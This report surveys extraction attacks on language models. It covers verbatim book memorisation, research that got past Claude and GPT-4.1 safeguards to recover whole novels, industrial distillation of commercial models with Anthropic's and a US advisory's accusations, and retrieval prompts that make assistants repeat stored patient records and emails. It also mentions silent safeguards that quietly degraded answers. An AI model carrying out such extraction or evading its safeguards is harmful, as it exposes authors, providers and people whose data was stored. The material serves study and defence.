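An author can learn little from average memorisation rates about whether a model has memorised a particular book. Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation separately for each of 50 books in 17 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers have used for training.

Two of the books were the first Harry Potter novel and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta. The table gives the share of each book that lies in 50-token passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability, if given the 50 tokens before:

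| Model and book | At least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Harry Potter | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, Harry Potter | 4.4% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B, Harry Potter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

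Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including *1984*, but even the largest models had not memorised most of the books. The average across Books3 was low for every model, which is accurate for the collection but badly misleading for Harry Potter. The project has since grown to 200 books, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues still report enormous variation in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*

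The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out the whole Harry Potter novel, with few errors, given only the first line of its first chapter. They used a search method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This method requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which commercial services don't give their customers.

### Whole books from commercial models

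Ahmed and colleagues tried to do the same through four commercial services in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They supplied no other text from the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers circumvented their safeguards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so when asked directly.

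The researchers scored the results with near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, a measure designed to tolerate small errors but ignore chance resemblances. It starts with every run of words that appears in both the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs separated by a word or two and discards any shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs separated by up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book.

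Suppose a model is asked for a 10,000-word story and produces two matching 70-word runs separated by five wrong words, plus a matching 60-word run elsewhere. The first two runs join into one passage with 140 matching words, which counts toward nv-recall. The 60-word run doesn't count, although it is probably a copy too. The nv-recall is 140 divided by 10,000, or 1.4%.

The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

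| Model | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tried 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. Claude also produced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, extraction failed at the first step with all four models. But a low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words.

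These scores don't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each service and mostly report the best run. GPT-4.1's 4% partly measures how well its safeguards worked, since it refused to continue past the end of Harry Potter's first chapter, and starting afresh at each chapter recovered more of the text.

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, so a random selection from a library would probably have produced much lower scores. Extraction is also an impractical way to pirate a novel, because the Claude copy cost $120, far more than a paperback, and still contained errors.

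The team notified the four companies in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the services.

### When a copied passage proves that a text was in the training data

A model can memorise only text that it trained on, so if a passage in its output is memorised, the model must have trained on that passage or something nearly identical. This is why Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim output as evidence that a passage was in the training data. However, the model might have guessed the passage or copied it from the prompt.

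Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often that happens. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and compared Wikipedia passages from that data with passages from articles dated after it:

| Task | Passages in the training data | Later passages |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 tokens supplied in the prompt | 70.1% | 70.6% |
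| Write the next 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| Write the next 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The last two figures for later passages are slightly cautious estimates of the false positive rate. Repeating supplied text is not evidence of memorisation. With 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be lucky guesses. With 50, the model completed one of the 5,000 later passages, and that passage contained text from before the cutoff.

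The two groups differ in date, the same flaw that undermined many membership tests. If newer articles are harder to predict, the false positive rate is higher than these figures suggest. That could matter for a single 50-token match, but it hardly matters for the passages of 100 words or more that Ahmed and colleagues counted. A hundred words is about 133 tokens, and even a model that could guess nine out of ten tokens in an unfamiliar book would get 133 in a row right less than once in a million attempts. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training data ended, and as expected, none of the models could continue it.

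Such a match is weaker evidence of where the model got the text. A model could have learned a page of a novel from a pirated copy or from fans quoting it online. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these sources by searching two huge collections of web text for passages that commercial models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but that share fell to roughly 13% when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web in some form, which weakens the case that the models must have learned them from complete books.

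### What a failed extraction shows

A failed extraction doesn't show that a text was absent from a model's training data. Pythia 12B reproduced almost none of Harry Potter, even though its training data included Books3, which contains the novel.

A model may also have memorised a passage too weakly for anyone to extract it. Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested for this by pairing books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, such as *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel. They gave Llama 3.1 70B every 50-token stretch of both books and calculated the probability of the next 50. After excluding the new book's quotations from older works, they used its highest probability as a measure of how predictable Brown's prose could be without memorisation. They counted any passage in *The Da Vinci Code* with a higher probability as memorised.

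The thresholds for the four pairs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, equivalent to a typical probability of 29% to 38% for each correct token. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*. A threshold taken from a single new book could easily be somewhat too low, but 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still counted as memorised when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher.

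Hardly anyone could extract most of that text. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers could expect to extract 12.3% of the novel exactly, or 18.7% if they allowed a few wrong tokens in each passage.

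Low scores on most books therefore show that customers are unlikely to obtain those books from the model. They are weak evidence about what the model has stored, and even weaker evidence about what the developer used for training.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Liu and colleagues reported much higher figures after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries of one author's books into prose, then gave them summaries of other books. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors.

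In September 2026, Cooper argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the headline measure was invalid. Liu and colleagues had collected 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, producing roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself. They counted any word of the book as reproduced if it fell within a matching run of five or more words. A run such as "two cups on the table" could easily match by chance. The summaries were also half as long as the excerpts and followed their order, so they may have given the model some of the wording.

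The original study's breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt and compared their results with unrelated books, but that comparison can't show how much of a book's wording a model could guess from its summary. A fair test would run the whole procedure on a book published after the model was trained.

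Some of the results still hold. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which are very hard to attribute to chance or to a summary. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of memorised text. However, the 90% figure isn't good evidence of how much text it could expose.

None of these studies tested a commercial model released in 2026. Larger models tend to memorise more, but companies may have strengthened their safeguards, so the results may not apply to the newest models.

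### What each defence leaves in the weights

Removing duplicates from the training data is the only common defence that acts before the model memorises anything, but it works less well than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues compared the ordinary version of Pythia 6.9B with one trained on data without duplicate documents. From a billion tokens of output, they extracted about 1.28 million different 50-token sequences from the ordinary version and 1.31 million from the deduplicated one. They attributed this to the coarse method of removal, which compared only whole documents. If a hundred different web pages quote the same poem, this method keeps all of them, and the model still trains on the poem a hundred times.

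Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of what it has memorised in place. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after this kind of training, and Liu and colleagues compared them. The earlier version reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. It scored up to 92% on the five-word measure, while the later version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the later version on Murakami raised its score to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Chance matches could inflate all of these figures, but they would not explain why the score fell and then recovered.

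An output filter compares the model's text with protected works before the customer sees it and blocks any match, leaving the model itself unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro's service sometimes returned an empty answer with the title of the book and a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that Google keeps copies of the books for comparison, although a filter could also work from short digital fingerprints. Ahmed and colleagues encountered the same filter and still extracted most of Harry Potter.

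Filters also protect only the service they run on. For open models, and for hosts that hold a customer's model file, the risk of extraction depends on how much training text the weights contain.

### Why differential privacy doesn't measure extraction risk

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that differential privacy does not necessarily prevent extraction, because it limits how much a record can change the probability of an output, while extraction depends on how high that probability is.

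Take a model trained with ε = 1, and consider the chance that it writes out a particular passage when prompted. The two limits that apply to membership tests apply here as well:

| Passage | Probability without the record | Highest probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| A private account number | 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion |
| A much-quoted page of a novel | 30% | 74% |

The guarantee protects the account number very well but does little for the novel, because other records in the training data contain the same page. Even if the record had no effect, the model would still produce the page three times in ten. That doesn't help the novelist, though it may be harmless for privacy because the page was never secret.

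Conversely, suppose a model trained without any such guarantee raises the account number's probability from one in a billion to one in a million. In a membership test, that thousandfold increase could be strong evidence that the number was in the training data, but getting the model to write the number would still take about a million attempts. Liu, Evans and Xiong fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron and found fragments of both kinds. The model was likely to output some fragments even though training had barely changed their probability, while the probability of others had risen sharply but remained tiny.

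One proposal is to measure extraction risk directly, by the number of queries an attacker would need. A service is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if getting any protected sequence of *l* tokens takes at least 2^*b* queries on average, which is about a million for *b* = 20. Llama 1 30B completes the *Gatsby* sentence within three attempts on average, so its *b* could be at most about 1.5.

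## Training rival models on the answers of Claude, GPT and Gemini

A rival developer wants a model that writes code and solves problems about as well as the original. A few pages of the original's training text, or only its last layer, are of little use for this. Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), can get the developer part of the way there. In 2026, Anthropic and then three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

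### From recorded answers to a new model

The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, records the answers and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains the student on the remaining answers, adjusting the student's parameters to make the teacher's words more probable.

The model being trained is usually capable already, so even a small set of answers can be useful. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

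A student learns faster if it sees the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose a teacher completes "Take the tablets with" using "food" 60% of the time, "water" 25% and "milk" 15%, while the student's probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. A training step changes the student's logit for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. With full probabilities, the targets are the teacher's 60%, 25% and 15%. With text, the target is 100% for the word the teacher happened to write and zero for the other two:

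| What the student sees | Push on "food" | Push on "water" | Push on "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| "food" (60% of answers) | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| "water" (25% of answers) | −0.40 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| "milk" (15% of answers) | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.70 |

The three text rows, weighted by how often each word comes up, average to exactly the first row. Text therefore provides the same signal on average, but with a lot of noise. A student model that happens to see "milk" moves the wrong way, and it takes many more answers to get the same result. Commercial services return few or no token probabilities, so anyone distilling their models has to work mostly from text.

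The teacher can also grade several answers written by the student, and training then rewards the student for the answers that scored well. *JudgeStealer* copies the grading skill from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and uses fewer queries by asking only for scores. If three answers to a question score 9, 6 and 4, the attacker can work out the ranking and all three pairwise comparisons without further queries. Comparisons worked out this way agreed with the graders' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time, and the best copy was 87% accurate at comparing pairs.

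### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

If a teacher model solves a ten-step problem and returns only "42", a student model can learn to match the question with 42 but has to discover the steps itself. Writing out the steps gives the student ten examples of what to do next, many of them useful in other problems. Reasoning models write out steps like these before they answer, often in thousands of tokens.

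OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1 in 2024 and shows customers a summary instead. Anthropic has measured how training on summaries compares with training on full reasoning. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. Summaries evidently remove something useful but leave a great deal. The comparison doesn't show how much either student learned from Claude, since the students may have been able to solve some of the problems before distillation.

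Hidden reasoning is a loss for honest customers too, who might have used it to check an answer.

### What the student gets and what it doesn't

In distillation, the student learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task that the developer sampled, so a student trained on code written by Claude won't necessarily learn anything from Claude about contract law. Distillation doesn't recover the teacher's parameters, whereas exact extraction can do so for small networks. The student may have a different design and be a tenth of the teacher's size.

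A student can also become good at a task without sounding like its teacher. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six distillation methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, with Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. With 1,000 queries each, a method that kept only the final answers produced a student with an average accuracy of 61.05% on six tests, almost the same as the best method's 61.12%. But that student scored 0.07 on a measure of how closely its wording resembled the teacher's, compared with 0.34 for the student from the most accurate method.

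Training on more answers didn't reliably improve the student. The simplest method, plain training on the teacher's text, gave accuracies of 60.7% with 100 answers, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. These similar scores suggest that the student already had most of the ability, though the published tables don't include its score before training. A weaker student, or a less familiar task, might have shown much larger gains.

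### Anthropic's account of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
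| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is one way to get the kind of training data that providers try to withhold.

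Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of the distillation operation.

The queries were probably cheap. If a typical answer had 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $390,000 at $15 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek's about $4,500.

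Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic's post describes the evidence without publishing the records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. However, it says that other firms saw the same actors on their own platforms.

### The US advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies'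 development strategy.

The advisory lists the models that each company supposedly used, and some entries can't be right as written. It says that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed:

| Listed source | Released | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
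| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI release. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

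The agencies may have had later versions in mind. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name until December, when it released V3.2, which could have been trained on all the listed sources. But three of those sources came out in August and September 2025, too late for a campaign that ended in mid-2025. The dates in MiniMax's entry conflict too, because it lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for M2, released that October.

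Other entries are plausible. According to the advisory, Moonshot used GPT-4o to help train Kimi K2, which it released more than a year after GPT-4o came out. Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released free for anyone to download and build on.

The careless dating makes the list weak evidence about the January 2025 version of R1, whose low cost and strong results started much of this argument, though the distillation may still have happened. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model at that time, isn't on DeepSeek's list.

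### How much does distillation explain?

In exchanges with reviewers for a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models.

Reuters reported that when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called distillation a standard method and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

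In its post, Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, since developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data in languages other than Chinese. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate programming agents. The government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but didn't tell companies to distil American models.

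These documents are better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs than the advisory is, because the researchers say so themselves. But they are mostly about small, specialised projects, and they don't establish how much the leading Chinese models depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

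The published counts don't settle the question either. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. But examples used late in training have far more influence per token than web pages do. One late stage of R1's training used about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 good ones would be a substantial share of such a set. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it detected, all of them with Claude.

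If distillation matters a lot, blocking it should slow the companies down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers some evidence that it has. Z.AI missed a November release date for its GLM-5.5 model, and a single anonymous person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. Further delays will be hard to interpret, because a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November.

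### Spotting the traffic

No single question gives a distiller away, so detectors look at questions in bulk. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. They then compare a batch of new queries with past queries from honest users:

score = similarity within the new batch + similarity within honest traffic − 2 × similarity between the two.

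Each term is an average over pairs of queries. If the new batch is honest traffic, all three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. Suppose instead that the average similarity is 0.8 between a distiller's queries, 0.5 between honest queries, and 0.4 between the two groups. The score is then 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. The detector raises an alarm when a score is higher than 95% of the scores it gets from comparing honest batches with each other.

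In batches of 1,500 queries, it performed as follows:

| Share of the batch from an attacker | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

These tests favoured the detector because the attackers' queries often came from a different source than honest users' queries. In some cases, attackers sent queries built from Wikipedia text to a service that normally handled something else, such as film reviews.

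Liu, Zhao and colleagues later tried the same detector on two other attacks, with batches of 50. It caught every batch from an attack that generates its own questions and follow-ups, but none from an attack that takes its questions mostly from real users' chats. Two older detectors each flagged 5% of the second attack's batches. One of them also flagged one of the only four honest batches in the test.

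A distiller who asks what ordinary people ask is therefore very hard to spot from the questions alone. Anthropic also describes signs that don't depend on the content of the questions, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Some developers may instead buy recorded conversations from third parties, a route that Martindale calls elusive. None of these signs helps detect them, because they never query the model.

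### Planting useless knowledge

A provider could waste suspected distillers' queries instead of blocking them. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) built a trap for attackers who choose each new question from names mentioned in earlier answers. Once a user looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence to its answers that mentions an obscure topic, such as the ancient theory of bodily humours. An attacker who asks about that topic gets an answer that mentions three more. The planted facts are true, so they don't misinform anyone, but they don't help the student model with the medical, financial or legal questions the attacker wants it to handle.

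After 500 queries, the trap reduced the student's average agreement with its teacher, GPT-4.1, from 44.0% to 37.8%. On one set of medical exam questions, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the trap, but the margin may be narrow. The trap starts at a suspicion score of 0.6, and 5% of scores among simulated heavy but honest users could lie above 0.57. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 1.3% of the ordinary questions.

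The trap has almost no effect on an attacker who works through a fixed list of questions, because that attacker never takes the bait. When the attackers it was designed for tried to avoid detection, the reduction in agreement fell to as little as 1.1 percentage points.

### Altering the answers

A provider can also change the answers themselves so that they are still useful to read but worse to train on. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. Antidistillation sampling steers the choice of tokens towards ones that a stand-in student would learn badly from. DOGe retrains part of the model for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each finished answer before sending it. The table shows the students' average accuracy after 1,000 queries:

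| How the student learned | Normal answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From answers to ordinary questions | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| From answers to generated follow-ups | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| By comparing its answers with the teacher's | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with the altered answers. These students learned from 1,000 answers, but the accused companies collected millions, so the effects could differ in size in a real campaign.

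Three further defences in the benchmark put a hidden statistical mark in the answers so that the owner can later find it in a student, but none worked consistently. One test gave overwhelming evidence of its mark (a chance of about 1 in 40 million) in a student that had trained only on unmarked answers, so an owner relying on that test could accuse an innocent developer.

The tenth defence checks whether a suspect model answers test questions as the teacher does, without altering the teacher's answers. It ranked most of the models trained on the teacher's answers below models that weren't. A smaller Qwen model scored highest, and it probably resembles the teacher because the same company trained both.

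### What the defences cost honest users

Altering answers affects everyone who receives them. In Dai and Dong's comparison, adding noise to all outputs made them 2.1% worse for legitimate users, and adding a watermark made them 4.8% worse. On one financial test, the noise made the student model agree with its teacher more often.

Changing answers only for suspected distillers limits the damage, but the provider must then decide whether to tell them. The US advisory recommends altering their answers subtly. Before the advisory, WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered answers to suspected distillers without notice, and that it would now visibly pass such requests to another model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says instead that distillation already had a visible fallback and that the silent changes applied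 to work on frontier AI development.

Researchers had good reason to object to hidden safeguards, because someone who tests a model and gets a poor result can't tell whether the model is weak or a safeguard made it look weak. A visible safeguard avoids this problem but lets attackers learn what triggers it.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described measures that, on early evidence, had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Under the main measures, new customers can no longer edit Claude's earlier turns in a conversation, older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and classifiers block attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges them for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

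Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. The figure also concerns reasoning, but distillers can still collect final answers and summaries. Some may move to a provider with weaker defences.

These defenses also affect honest customers. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, up to 1,000 in every million honest requests could fail, and customers would still pay for them. Anthropic also warns on a help page that developers may have to adjust programs that change the available tools partway through a conversation or rewrite earlier parts of it, for instance to shorten it. The company says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic.

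### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

A model owner's most direct claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The account holder may be a reseller in another country, and a developer who bought the recorded answers may never have accepted any terms.

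Copyright probably gives AI companies little protection against rivals that train on their models' answers. US law protects works by human authors, and in 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine can't be the author. Even if some answers qualified, OpenAI's terms assign its rights in them to the customer. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or ideas, so it wouldn't stop a rival model from learning how to solve a problem.

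US trade secret law is more promising for owners. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it forbids acquiring that information by "improper means". The federal statute counts theft and misrepresentation as improper, but it expressly allows reverse engineering, such as buying a product and studying it to find out how it works. Asking a model questions and learning from its answers looks a lot like reverse engineering.

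*Compulife v. Newman* shows that mass querying can still break the law. Compulife maintained a database of life insurance premiums and ran a public website that gave free quotes to anyone who entered their details. Competitors hired a hacker whose bot requested quotes for every combination of details in two postal areas and saved more than 43 million quotes. The competitors then used the data to offer quotes on their own websites.

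The trial judge ruled against Compulife's trade secret claim, largely because every quote was available to the public. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that ruling aside. It held that the database could still be a secret even though the individual quotes weren't, and that using a bot to take more quotes than any human could might count as improper means. Compulife won on this point back in the trial court, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2024.

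Anthropic could argue that 13 million exchanges with Claude are the same sort of taking, and that opening accounts under false pretences is misrepresentation. The comparison is weaker because the hacker's bot copied entries out of the database, and enough entries amount to the database itself. A distiller gets none of the model's parameters, and 13 million answers are a tiny fraction of those the model could give. Anthropic would also have to persuade a court that a model's general ability is a secret, even though the company sells answers that demonstrate it.

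A model's hidden reasoning is probably the strongest ground for a trade secret claim, because the owner keeps it from customers and spends money to do so. A ban on reverse engineering in the terms of use might also help, but it's unsettled whether breaking that ban counts as acquiring the secret by improper means.

Owners also face questions about consistency. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points out that the US Justice Department had defended AI companies' training on copyrighted text as fair use only days before the agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on those companies' outputs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that commentators made the same point in February about Anthropic, which had recently agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

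No court has had to resolve any of this. Anthropic did not announce a lawsuit when it made its accusations in February, and by early December 2026 no American developer appears to have sued any of the six companies over distillation. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the US government had not added Chinese model developers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the allegations. It does not seem to have done so since. The November chip rule limits the companies' computing power whether or not they distil.

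Two proposals in Congress would restrict government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Pentagon and also cover models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Neither had become law when Zhou wrote, and neither would make it illegal to distil an American model.

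## Leakage of a customer's documents and fine-tuning data

A business that rents a language model often wants it to use information that the model's developer never had. A hospital, for example, might want an assistant that answers staff questions using the hospital's guidelines and patient letters. Once the hospital adds these documents, anyone who can query the assistant may be able to extract some of their contents.

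The hospital can add its data in two ways. Fine-tuning on the hospital's records changes the model's parameters. Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged and keeps the documents in a separate store. The system looks up passages relevant to each question and gives both to the model.

### How retrieval works

The system splits each document into chunks, perhaps a paragraph long. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to chunks with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and inserts their text into the prompt. The language model then writes its answer.

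Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a nurse asks how to treat sarcoidosis, and the question's embedding is (1, 0). If every embedding has length 1, the usual measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products:

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about a named patient with sarcoidosis | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
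| Guideline on treating sarcoidosis | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 |
| Visitor parking | (0, 1) | 0 |

If the system inserts the best two chunks, the model receives the guideline the nurse needs and a letter the nurse may not be allowed to see. The model might repeat the letter's text, or give an answer so specific that it reveals the letter exists.

Neither leak depends on memorisation. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 32B repeated text from its prompt far more often than it reproduced training text, so a document in the prompt is much easier to extract than one in the training data.

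### Getting the text of stored documents

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built retrieval systems on 500,000 emails from Enron and 200,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. They sent each system 250 prompts that combined text to steer the search with a request to repeat whatever it found. They counted a prompt as successful if the answer contained at least 20 tokens copied from the store. GPT-3.5-turbo gave these results:

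| Store | Chunks retrieved | Successful prompts | Different excerpts copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 331 | 115 | 106 |
| Enron emails | 452 | 116 | 122 |

Nearly half the prompts worked, even though they had no specific target. When the researchers asked about specific diseases instead, 250 prompts extracted 148 patient conversations from the same model.

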